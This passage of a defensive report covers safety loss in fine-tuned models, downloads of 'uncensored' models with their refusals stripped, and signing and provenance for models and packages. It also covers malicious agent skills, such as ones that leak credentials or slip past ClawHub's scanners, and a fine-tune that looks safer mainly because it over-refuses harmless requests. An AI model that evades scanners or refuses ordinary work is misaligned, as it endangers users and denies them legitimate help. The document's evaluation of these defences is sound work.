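| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama-3.2-1B | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama-3.2-1B | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | +6.2 | −0.5 |
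| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for Llama. Their average includes Meta's original Llama-3.2-1B, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, which scored 17.5 points below the chat version. The seven actual fine-tunes lost an average of 3.1 points. Excluding the original model has an even larger effect on a separate score for refusing to help with cyberattacks, reducing the average loss from 4.8 points to 0.6.

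The four Qwen fine-tunes were slightly safer on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5. The model with the largest gain also accepted far fewer harmless requests, so its safety score may have improved mainly because it refused more requests of all kinds.

The test may understate how unsafe some of these models are in ordinary use. Han and Takahashi gave every model standing instructions to refuse unsafe, illegal or unethical requests. This could help explain why "Abliterated", whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points. Users who download such a model may not give it those instructions.

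Model cards were little help in telling the fine-tunes apart. Han and Takahashi gathered 2,688 models built from four small base models and kept the 1,298 whose cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety. Using an AI judge, they found that only 147 of these cards (11%) described any safety-related aims or measures. Among the models they tested, both those with safety notes and those without ranged from almost unchanged to much worse on some metrics.

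A direct comparison of popular and unpopular fine-tunes looks feasible. Harmful compliance in the 105 fine-tunes behind the first table has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If published fine-tunes vary as much, researchers could test about 63 popular and 63 unpopular ones and have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups. They would need to match the groups by model size, base model and purpose, so that they didn't mistake differences in these for an effect of popularity.

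### Models that people download because they don't refuse

Some publishers remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored". A scan for malicious code may find nothing wrong with such a model, and its downloads may be genuine. But many people chose it because it answers requests that a safety test would expect it to refuse.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of apparently modified models on Hugging Face. By 9 September 2025, they had about 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Modified models therefore account for a small share of the site's downloads, but the repositories with known counts average about 5,500 each. Twenty accounts are responsible for 86% of the modified models' downloads.

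Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Nonsensical answers counted as refusals, so incoherence could only have made the modified models look safer. The choice of judge could not easily explain so large a gap. Sokhansanj selected the models by family, size and release date, however, and did not test whether the more downloaded ones complied more often. These figures come from the original article, to which Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page correction in January.

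The 8,608 repositories probably include some models that still refuse normally, because the search used broad terms such as "roleplay". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a similar search but then had an AI model sort the results. The AI model rejected about 30% of the 17,727 candidates. The remaining 12,360 repositories included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run. The rest were merged models and datasets. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

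On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The copies are separate repositories with their own download counts, so the original's count may greatly understate how many people use the model. If Hugging Face removes the original, the copies remain available. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, when a new tool made modification easier.

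People have legitimate reasons to want these models, such as studying an attack or writing crime fiction that other models refuse to write. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a modified model, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. All 1,643 together had more than 11,600 stars, but stars don't show what people wanted the applications for.

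Low refusal rates can also be a selling point for businesses. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. Other people had made 73 copies of it by the time 10a Labs collected its data. Many downloads may be good evidence to a buyer who wants such a model that it works as advertised, but the same count could be evidence of danger to a company choosing a model to answer questions from the public.

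### Widely adopted base models

The most popular base models come from organisations that can afford to test them thoroughly, but the models' documentation often includes little about the risks of modification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined ten model families released in 2025, selecting the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most total downloads on Hugging Face. It checked the documentation for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open-weight models.

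Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting or filtering training data for safety, though some did so in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its models, the gpt-oss models, after deliberately retraining them to be harmful. None described a gradual release, a way to trace modified copies, or training meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these five measures.

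The developers may have used safeguards they didn't describe, and several publish separate safety filters to use with their models. However, a company that chooses one of these models for its popularity usually can't learn from the documentation how well the model's refusals will survive fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's models show that adoption can grow quickly despite known weaknesses. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that downloads of the models were growing fast and that the models were weak at resisting malicious instructions. The US government has an interest in American companies staying ahead of Chinese ones, so CAISI's conclusion is worth comparing with other tests.

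Two of the studies above found that smaller models DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 often complied with harmful requests. In Sokhansanj's test, the Qwen-based model with 14 billion parameters complied with 39% of unsafe requests, the highest rate among the five unmodified models, while the other four averaged about 14%. Cao and colleagues found that the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters complied with 44% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

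The smallest model in the same series, however, was the safest of the four in the *SafeTune* test, giving harmful answers to 5.8% of requests. The three studies used different requests and judges, and none tested the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, so they neither confirm nor refute CAISI's finding. They suggest that models in the same series can behave very differently.

Companies often adopt models for reasons unrelated to refusals. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well, according to the news site The Record. The chairs consider this a security risk. If these are the main reasons for a model's popularity, its download count is better evidence of price and performance than of safety.

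A company that chooses a model because it is easy to customise will probably fine-tune it, and safety tests of the original may then no longer apply. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 percentage points after only 200 training examples.

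## Publisher identity, signed files and better counts

Some public signals are harder to fake than an ordinary download count. Applying Spence's test to each one means asking what a harmful publisher would have to spend or risk to produce it.

### Counts that are harder to inflate

A registry can count distinct users instead of requests, so that a script that downloads a skill 20,000 times from one account adds only one to the count. ClawHub already counts installs this way, and Hugging Face has the data to do something similar for models. The access logs it sells to publishers list a scrambled user ID for each request, or a scrambled internet address if the visitor isn't logged in, and distinguish GET requests from HEAD requests. A count based on addresses would still be rough, because an office may share one address and an attacker may use thousands.

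Counting accounts makes fraud more expensive, but not by much. If installs from separate accounts cost as much as GitHub stars did in 2024, meeting Vercel's threshold of 1,000 installs would cost $100 to $2,000. By comparison, the attackers behind the fake Cursor extension took about $500,000 from one developer.

Removing suspicious accounts, which StarScout's method would allow, raises the price of fake stars because sellers can't keep reusing the same accounts. A registry could also give less weight to accounts with little history. Sellers would then have to keep accounts looking active for months or steal them from real people. But this would also count real newcomers for less, and they may have given Langflow many of its suspicious-looking stars.

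A registry could also count the projects that depend on a package. Building on a package takes more commitment than clicking a star, and most of the few packages linked to StarScout's suspected campaigns had no public dependents. But a publisher can create dependent packages for free, so the registry would have to count only those with real users of their own. The measure is also of little use for agent skills, because usually nothing else is built on a skill and even an excellent one may have no dependents.

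A separate download count for each version would stop a new release from inheriting the popularity of earlier ones. The malicious release of postmark-mcp would have shown zero downloads on its first day. npm already publishes weekly downloads by version. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, used them to show that the latest version was the most downloaded for only 540 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A developer who preferred the most downloaded version would therefore often get an old one, missing new security fixes as well as malicious updates, since both start at zero.

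Even a perfect count of each version's real users would measure only use. Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promised privacy, had more than 6 million users on Chrome and an average rating of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews. The security company Koi found that it copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services and sent them to the publisher's servers, even with the VPN turned off. Koi does not suggest that the users were fake. Users could tell whether the VPN worked, but not what else the extension was doing.

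### What a badge checks

Urban VPN Proxy also had a "Featured" badge from Google. Google says that its staff review every extension before awarding the badge, and that featured extensions follow its technical best practices and meet "a high standard of user experience and design". Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. The eight listings together had more than 8 million users, and seven of them had badges.

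Koi concludes that someone at Google reviewed the extension and found it acceptable. But Google may have reviewed a version earlier than 5.5.0, which introduced the copying on 9 July 2025 and which browsers installed automatically. If so, the badge had the same weakness as a download count, because it carried over to code that nobody had reviewed.

The publisher was not anonymous either. Koi traced it to a company affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy stated that it collected AI conversations and disclosed them for marketing. In the store listing, however, the developer declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Publishers who can be identified take a greater risk if they steal openly, because victims can sue or call the police. Being identifiable may do less to deter a company that believes its privacy policy protects it.

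*Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes another extension that had the same Google badge and collected AI chats. It was a ChatGPT extension with 600,000 users. Researchers discovered it in December 2025, and it is no longer available.

Other badges show only identity. GitHub displays "Verified" on an organisation's profile once the organisation proves that it controls a web domain, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. An impostor could not verify openai.com without taking control of it, but could buy a new domain for a few dollars and verify that. The badge therefore helps people who check which domain was verified, but does little for anyone who looks only for the word "Verified".

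Git, the system Hugging Face uses to store models, lets people put any name on a change they upload. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that publishers can sign their changes with a private key and add the matching public key to their account. The site then marks those changes "Verified". The mark shows only that the change came from someone with the account's key, and an attacker with a new account can get it for free.

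### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

Attackers can steal a reputation instead of building one. On 31 March 2026, someone took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, covering 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI, and could identify or infer the publishing account for 21 of the npm releases. Each of those 21 came from an account that had published the package before, so a user who checked the publisher's name would have noticed nothing wrong.

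Stronger logins make this kind of theft harder. According to PyPI (2025), more than 52% of its active users have phishing-resistant two-factor login. PyPI also checks regularly for expired domains, because someone who buys the domain of a maintainer's old email address may be able to reset the maintainer's password.

On Hugging Face, an attacker could take over a trusted publisher's name by registering it after the publisher deleted its account. Programs load a model by the publisher's name and the model's name, so they would load whatever the attacker uploaded under the same names. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, looked for deleted publishers whose models Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered. They registered one such name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the models, the code ran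 on both services.

A change of ownership can make the problem harder to notice. If a publisher transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, those programs start loading the attacker's model without interruption. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects, some with many stars, that referred to names anyone could claim.

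The two researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services, but they demonstrated the attack on real systems. Since they reported it in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocked deployment of those models. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that the underlying risk remained.

### Signing a model file, step by step

Digital signatures can show that a file came from a particular publisher. When a laboratory releases a model's parameters in a single file, a program can compute the file's hash, a short code that depends on every byte. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. A user can compare the downloaded file's hash with the one the laboratory published. But if the file and the published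 hash are on the same web page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

A signature links the hash to a publisher. Traditionally, the laboratory signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and users check the signature with a public certificate, as NVIDIA describes. The laboratory must then protect the key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using temporary keys. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the process, which goes roughly as follows:

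1. The laboratory's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, and the laboratory logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that account and expires within minutes.
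4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the key.
5. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

The user must also decide whose signature to expect, and this is the step most likely to go wrong. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model includes the identity of the expected signer and the login service that authenticates them. The account that uploaded the malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the files with a valid signature. Only a user who already knew which identity OpenAI signs with would have noticed that someone else had signed them.

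Anyone, honest or not, can easily sign their own file, but forging someone else's signature requires stealing their account or key. A signature is therefore good evidence against impersonation and tampering, but not evidence that the signer is honest or careful. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain for machine learning models, lists risks including replacing a model with malware, training on poisoned data, and training with a vulnerable version of a framework. Signatures can expose the replacement, but if the training data were poisoned, the laboratory would sign the poisoned model and every signature check would pass.

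The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that provides free tools for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, which works with models of any size or format. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop it. OpenSSF also describes Google's work to bring Sigstore to Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) extends signing to the information that accompanies a model. There seems to be no published count of models on Hugging Face with such signatures.

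### Provenance on npm and PyPI

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. For an npm package, it names the source code repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the package. npm's *Viewing package provenance* says the site links to all of these and shows an error if the source code is no longer available. An attestation for a model could identify the training code and the datasets.

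Attestations usually go together with trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a project's automated workflow, so no maintainer needs to keep an upload password or token. As a result, attestations take little work for honest projects. When PyPI introduced them in November 2024, most projects already using trusted publishing did not have to change anything, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024).

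Adoption of attestations looks much higher when one counts uploads instead of packages. PyPI reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 had an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. But *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), which examined the latest release of each package, found attestations or similar records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Projects with frequent releases contribute many uploads and are probably more likely to automate them.

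Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 13 to 37 percentage points. A developer who prefers popular packages will therefore more often get one with a verifiable origin, but could also check for provenance directly.

Provenance identifies a package's source code, but users can't be sure that the package contains only what that code would produce. Solarin and colleagues checked this by rebuilding 34,005 packages from their public source code and comparing the results with the published files. They counted a match if the files were identical or differed only in details that don't affect how the program runs. The table shows the share of packages they could rebuild multiplied by the share of rebuilt packages that matched.

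| Registry | Matched, packages without provenance | Matched, packages with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 65% | 84% |
| RubyGems | 56% | 72% |
| PyPI | 32% | 75% |
| npm | 27% | 53% |

The provenance records account for little of the difference. When the researchers ignored the records and worked out the source version by other means, the match rate for the same packages fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance do better mainly because they build their packages more predictably. Popularity had little relationship with whether a package matched.

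A mismatch is also weak evidence of tampering. Among 134 packages examined more closely, the most common cause was a build tool or dependency whose version had changed since the original release. Nearly half of npm packages with provenance have a mismatch, so flagging them all would not help anyone find the malicious ones.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript libraries that had valid provenance. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker published 84 versions of 42 packages within about six minutes, all through TanStack's own trusted publisher.

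According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated workflow ran it with the project's own permissions before anyone had approved it. The code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that workflows share. When TanStack's release workflow later loaded those files, the attacker's code took a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so they looked the same as those of legitimate releases.

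Several reports said that the packages met SLSA's Level 3, but the SLSA project says that npm's provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot plant files in another's cache or reach the signing secrets. The project argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but it also concedes that no SLSA level covers the unsafe workflow that let the attacker in.

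The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also reached the software company Grafana Labs, but outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

Faking provenance this way takes more skill than buying stars or stealing a password, but it has happened more than once. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions, across 46 packages, that attackers had published through the project's own trusted publisher.

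Attestations can still help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision models. Two went through the project's own workflow, and two more went directly to PyPI with an old token and had no attestation. A user who required attestations would have rejected only the second pair. Martin-Jones says in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the records helped investigators work out what had happened.

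### Refusing releases with weaker evidence

If a package's releases usually have provenance, users can compare a new release with them. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, added an optional rule that blocks a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The rule ranks trusted publishing highest, then provenance alone, then no evidence.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 41 malicious releases. It flagged 17, including both malicious versions of axios. It missed both of LiteLLM's because LiteLLM had no attestations from before the attack to compare them with. Only 17.5% of all the npm packages that attackers had compromised had earlier evidence of this kind, although that share depends heavily on a few large campaigns.

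The rule also flagged 60 of 874 harmless releases from around the time of the attacks. A malicious release was about six times as likely as a harmless one to trigger it (41% versus 7%). But harmless releases are so much more common that most alerts will still be false.

One of those false alerts affects a security fix. In 2023, the maintainers of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a flaw in the current version and then published the same fix by hand for an older version. The second release, 6.3.1, had no provenance, so pnpm treats it as a "possible package takeover". When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule switched on, 16 installations failed, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1. Nearly a thousand public projects that use the rule have made an exception for that release.

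The rule would also be easy to evade, because it checks only whether evidence exists. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it, mostly by attaching provenance from a repository of their own. A registry could make this harder by letting each project declare which repository and workflow may publish its packages, and rejecting releases from anywhere else. An attacker would then have to compromise that workflow, as in the TanStack attack. But honest projects could no longer publish an urgent fix by hand.

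Waiting worked better. Half of the 41 malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. pnpm's rule flagged the other five, so using both would have stopped them all. But the sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and documented, and it probably underrepresents those that took longer to discover, like postmark-mcp.

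Waiting also relies on someone else examining the release in the meantime. If every user waited a day, that work would fall to security companies and the registries. PyPI says it dealt with 92% of malware reports in 2025 within 24 hours, but the 24 hours start when somebody reports the malware, not when the attacker uploads it.

### Pinning a version and watching for changes

Developers can also stop a tool from changing without their consent by pinning it to an exact version or hash. A program normally loads the latest version of a model from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano recommend setting "revision" to the identifier of a particular commit (a saved state of the repository). If an attacker later took over the publisher's name, that commit would not exist in the attacker's repository, and the program would stop with an error instead of loading the wrong model. A company that can't tolerate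 the interruption can keep its own copy of the model.

Python projects can use a lock file to list the exact packages to install and their hashes. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that the newer format also records who published each package. If a project that normally publishes through a workflow puts out a release without an attestation, the change appears in the lock file when a developer updates it.

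Pinning doesn't protect developers if the version they chose was already malicious, and it also keeps out security fixes. A project pinned to semver 6.3.0 is safe from any future takeover of the package, but it still has the flaw that 6.3.1 fixed. Developers who pin their tools therefore need a way to learn about fixes, such as security advisories, and have to review each update before accepting it.

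Some agent tools can change despite a pin. A pinned skill may tell the agent to download a script from a website, and the site's owner can replace that script at any time. A remote MCP server is even harder to pin because the user never has its code. The user's program could save the server's address and tool descriptions and ask for approval when either changes, but the operator could still change what a tool does without changing its description.

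Such alerts are useful only if they are rare enough for people to read. Santos-Grueiro tested alerts for a change in the identity that signs a package. They went off for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the identity includes the name of a code branch or version tag, which often changes between releases. Ignoring that name reduced the share to 13.9%. For MCP servers, an alert about a new host would probably be more useful than one about any change to the server's description, since Kraishan found that far fewer servers had changed hosts than descriptions.

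### What the registries support

The analyst firm RedMonk wrote in 2026 that trusted publishing, short-lived credentials and provenance were becoming standard across the major programming-language registries. The registries do offer these features, but the adoption figures show that most packages still don't use them. Registries can go further by letting projects disable the older publishing method. On crates.io, for example, a project can refuse uploads that use a stored token.

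On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face added a form of trusted publishing, which lets publishers upload models from an automated workflow without storing a secret token, according to its *Changelog*. This removes one thing that an attacker could steal, but the announcement doesn't mention an attestation that downloaders could check. Signed commits are also optional, so users can infer very little from a missing signature.

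Apart from its automatic scans and download limits, ClawHub requires little of publishers. In early 2026 it required a GitHub account at least a week old, so an attacker whose account it had blocked could qualify again by creating another and waiting a week.

The MCP registry does not store tool definitions or warn users when a server moves. Attestations might not help much there either. Kraishan could not get the source code for some servers, and for many of these, an attestation would lead to code that a user could not inspect.

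## Scanning and testing the tool or model itself

A signature can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not what the file does. Scanners and safety tests examine the tool or model directly, though every kind of check misses some problems.

### What each check can see

Malware scanning compares files with known malicious programs. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, a Google service that passes each file to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. Scanning works well for a known password stealer, but it can't judge a skill's written instructions or a model's answers.

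Static analysis searches a tool's code for risky patterns without running it. It can find new malware and honest mistakes, as long as somebody has written a rule for the pattern. But the rules don't account for the code's purpose, and a command that downloads and runs a program may be an attack or an ordinary installation step. When Kraishan checked a scanner's warnings about MCP servers by hand, only 56% were correct.

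A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether the skill does more than advertised. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices. A known OpenClaw maintainer had published it and it did its job, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without properly disclosing this. A malware scanner would probably not flag such a skill.

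Testers can also run a tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do real damage, and record what happens. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that organises files and sends some of them away for "review". The instructions look harmless, but the skill could leak login details if the folder contains them. Their system first uses a language model to list what a skill could access. It then writes a realistic task, fills the sandbox with suitable files and fake credentials, has an agent carry out the task, and judges the record of the agent's actions.

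A sandbox test shows only what happened during that run, and a harmful step may depend on a request the tester never makes. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Devil Wears Markdown* that a run with no suspicious behavior is not enough to conclude that a skill is harmless.

Sandbox testing is also slow. Pandey and colleagues describe an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that static analysis had marked as suspicious. Koc and colleagues call sandbox testing the most accurate check but difficult to apply to a whole registry. It may be more practical than they suggest. At five minutes per skill, the limit Truong-Le and colleagues set, 100 machines could run all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset once in less than two and a half days. But every update would need another run, and the AI model that operates the skills would add to the cost.

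### What a warning means when malicious skills are rare

In Snyk's sample, 1.9% of skills were malicious. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include 190 malicious ones and 9,810 harmless ones. If a scanner caught 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones (both rates are assumptions), it would flag 171 malicious skills and about 490 harmless ones. A flagged skill would then have about a 26% chance of being malicious. About 9,340 skills would pass, including 19 malicious ones, so a skill that passed would have about a 0.2% chance of being malicious.

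The scan is useful even though three out of four warnings are false. A developer who installs 50 skills at random has a 62% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If all 50 passed the scan, the chance is about 10%.

The same calculation is shorter with a likelihood ratio:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Before the scan, the odds that a skill is malicious are about 1 to 52. A warning is 18 times as likely for a malicious skill as for a harmless one (0.90/0.05), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 3. Popularity may be about equally likely for both, in which case the risk from a popular skill is still 1.9%. Checking popularity before scanning would then leave the risk at 26% after a warning and 0.2% after a clean result, the same as scanning alone.

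The result also depends on how common malicious skills are. In the dataset from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated review judged 206 of the 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%. If that were the true rate, a skill flagged by the same scanner would have only a 5% chance of being malicious.

### How well scanners have done in tests

The assumed scanner is somewhat better than the best balanced results in two small tests. Lan and Xiao's sandbox system caught 88% of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of 50 harmless ones. A scanner that relied on a language model's judgement caught 98% of the malicious skills but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones, so its warnings did little to distinguish between them.

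Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence helps AI agents tell malicious skills from harmless ones. They had the same group of agents judge 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and changed only the evidence.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and static analysis | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
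| Contents and sandbox record | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All of these | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The sandbox record made the biggest difference. Static analysis alone made the system flag too few skills as malicious, but it helped when combined with the sandbox record. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the full system's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

Larger tests show how much the results depend on the choice of skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanning tools, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 supposedly harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from many collections and trained simple text classifiers on some of those collections. The best classifier wrongly flagged 9% of harmless skills from the collections it was trained on and 62% of those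 from other collections, because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice.

The next table applies the 1.9% base rate to results from all four studies.

| Scanner and test | Caught | False alarms | Risk if flagged | Risk if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox system, Lan and Xiao | 88% | 8% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Full system, Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8% | 16% | 0.3% |
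| Sentry with a language model, *MalSkillBench* | 98% | 23% | 8% | 0.04% |
| VirusTotal, *MalSkillBench* | 22% | 0.1% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Cisco, Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cisco, *MalSkillBench* | 36% | 10% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Cisco, *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% | 4% | 1.9% |
| SkillFortify, *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25% | 50% | 1% | 2.8% |

Cisco's scanner caught between 2.5% and 91% of malicious skills, depending on the test. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only serious alerts and gave the scanner just the main instruction file. Detection rates therefore mean little unless readers know which alerts counted and what was scanned. SkillFortify's warnings were misleading in one test, where it flagged harmless skills twice as often as malicious ones.

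VirusTotal's near-zero false alarm rate comes from a test that favoured it. The 4,000 skills treated as harmless were the most downloaded on ClawHub, and they had already passed the registry's screening, which included VirusTotal, so most skills that it would have wrongly flagged may never have entered the test. Using downloads to decide which skills are harmless also assumes part of what a study of popularity should test. If a popular skill was in fact malicious, any scanner that caught it was marked as raising a false alarm.

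In the ClawHub dataset, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that the registry finally judged clean. It does much better on malicious skills from real attacks, catching 88% of the 703 in *MalSkillBench*. At those rates, a skill flagged by VirusTotal would have about a 28% chance of being malicious, close to the result for the assumed scanner.

### Too many warnings to act on

Scanners flag far more skills on real registries than are likely to be malicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analyser, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the access it requests. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills on ClawHub, but all three flagged only 0.7%. Blocking every flagged skill would remove more than half of ClawHub's catalogue, while blocking only those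 flagged by all three would miss most of the skills ClawHub eventually judged malicious.

Much of the disagreement is because the scanners measure different things. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes, because the skill uses the user's own login. The skill discloses this openly, and ClawHub's final review passed it. A SkillSpector warning often indicates how much damage a skill could do, which is useful to know even if the skill does only what it discloses.

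*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) checked whether warnings about skills held up in the context of the whole project. It compared each skill that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged with the documentation and code in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 combinations of skill and repository, only 15 (0.5%) still looked suspicious.

Some of the other 2,872 could still be harmful, because the researchers had a language model read only a few files from each repository, and an attacker can copy an honest project's code and documentation. But two reviewers inspected 18 repositories and judged them all harmless, which supports the conclusion that most of the warnings were false. The sample left out ClawHub's skills, which had no GitHub repositories to compare.

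Scanners flagged popular skills about as often as skills overall. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19% of all skills, 16% of those with more than 1,000 installs and 21% of those from repositories with more than 1,000 stars. Since most of the warnings were probably false, these figures are weak evidence about whether popular skills are safer.

### Five skills that evaded ClawHub's scanners

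Malicious skills can also get past several scanners. In June 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills it had found between February and May. ClawHub had not blocked them, even though the registry had added VirusTotal and its own automated review. Two installed programs that steal information from Macs, and a third delivered similar malware. Another recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the fifth drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

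Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate. Five is small for a large registry. If 1.9% of 67,453 skills were malicious and a scanner caught 90% of them, it would still miss about 128.

Attackers can also test malicious skills against a scanner before publishing them. Lan and Xiao simulated this by repeatedly rewriting 20 malicious skills to look less suspicious. The static scanners mostly failed after one or two rounds, but the sandbox system still caught at least 19 of the 20 each time. However, the rewriting targeted the static scanners, so an attacker who designed a skill to behave well in a sandbox might do better.

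### Testing a fine-tune against its base

To check whether a fine-tuned model has lost its safeguards, a tester can compare it with the model it came from. At minimum, the tester gives both models the same prompts, with the same settings and system prompt. The prompts should include several hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones that sound risky, such as how to "kill" a computer program, to catch a model that refuses everything.

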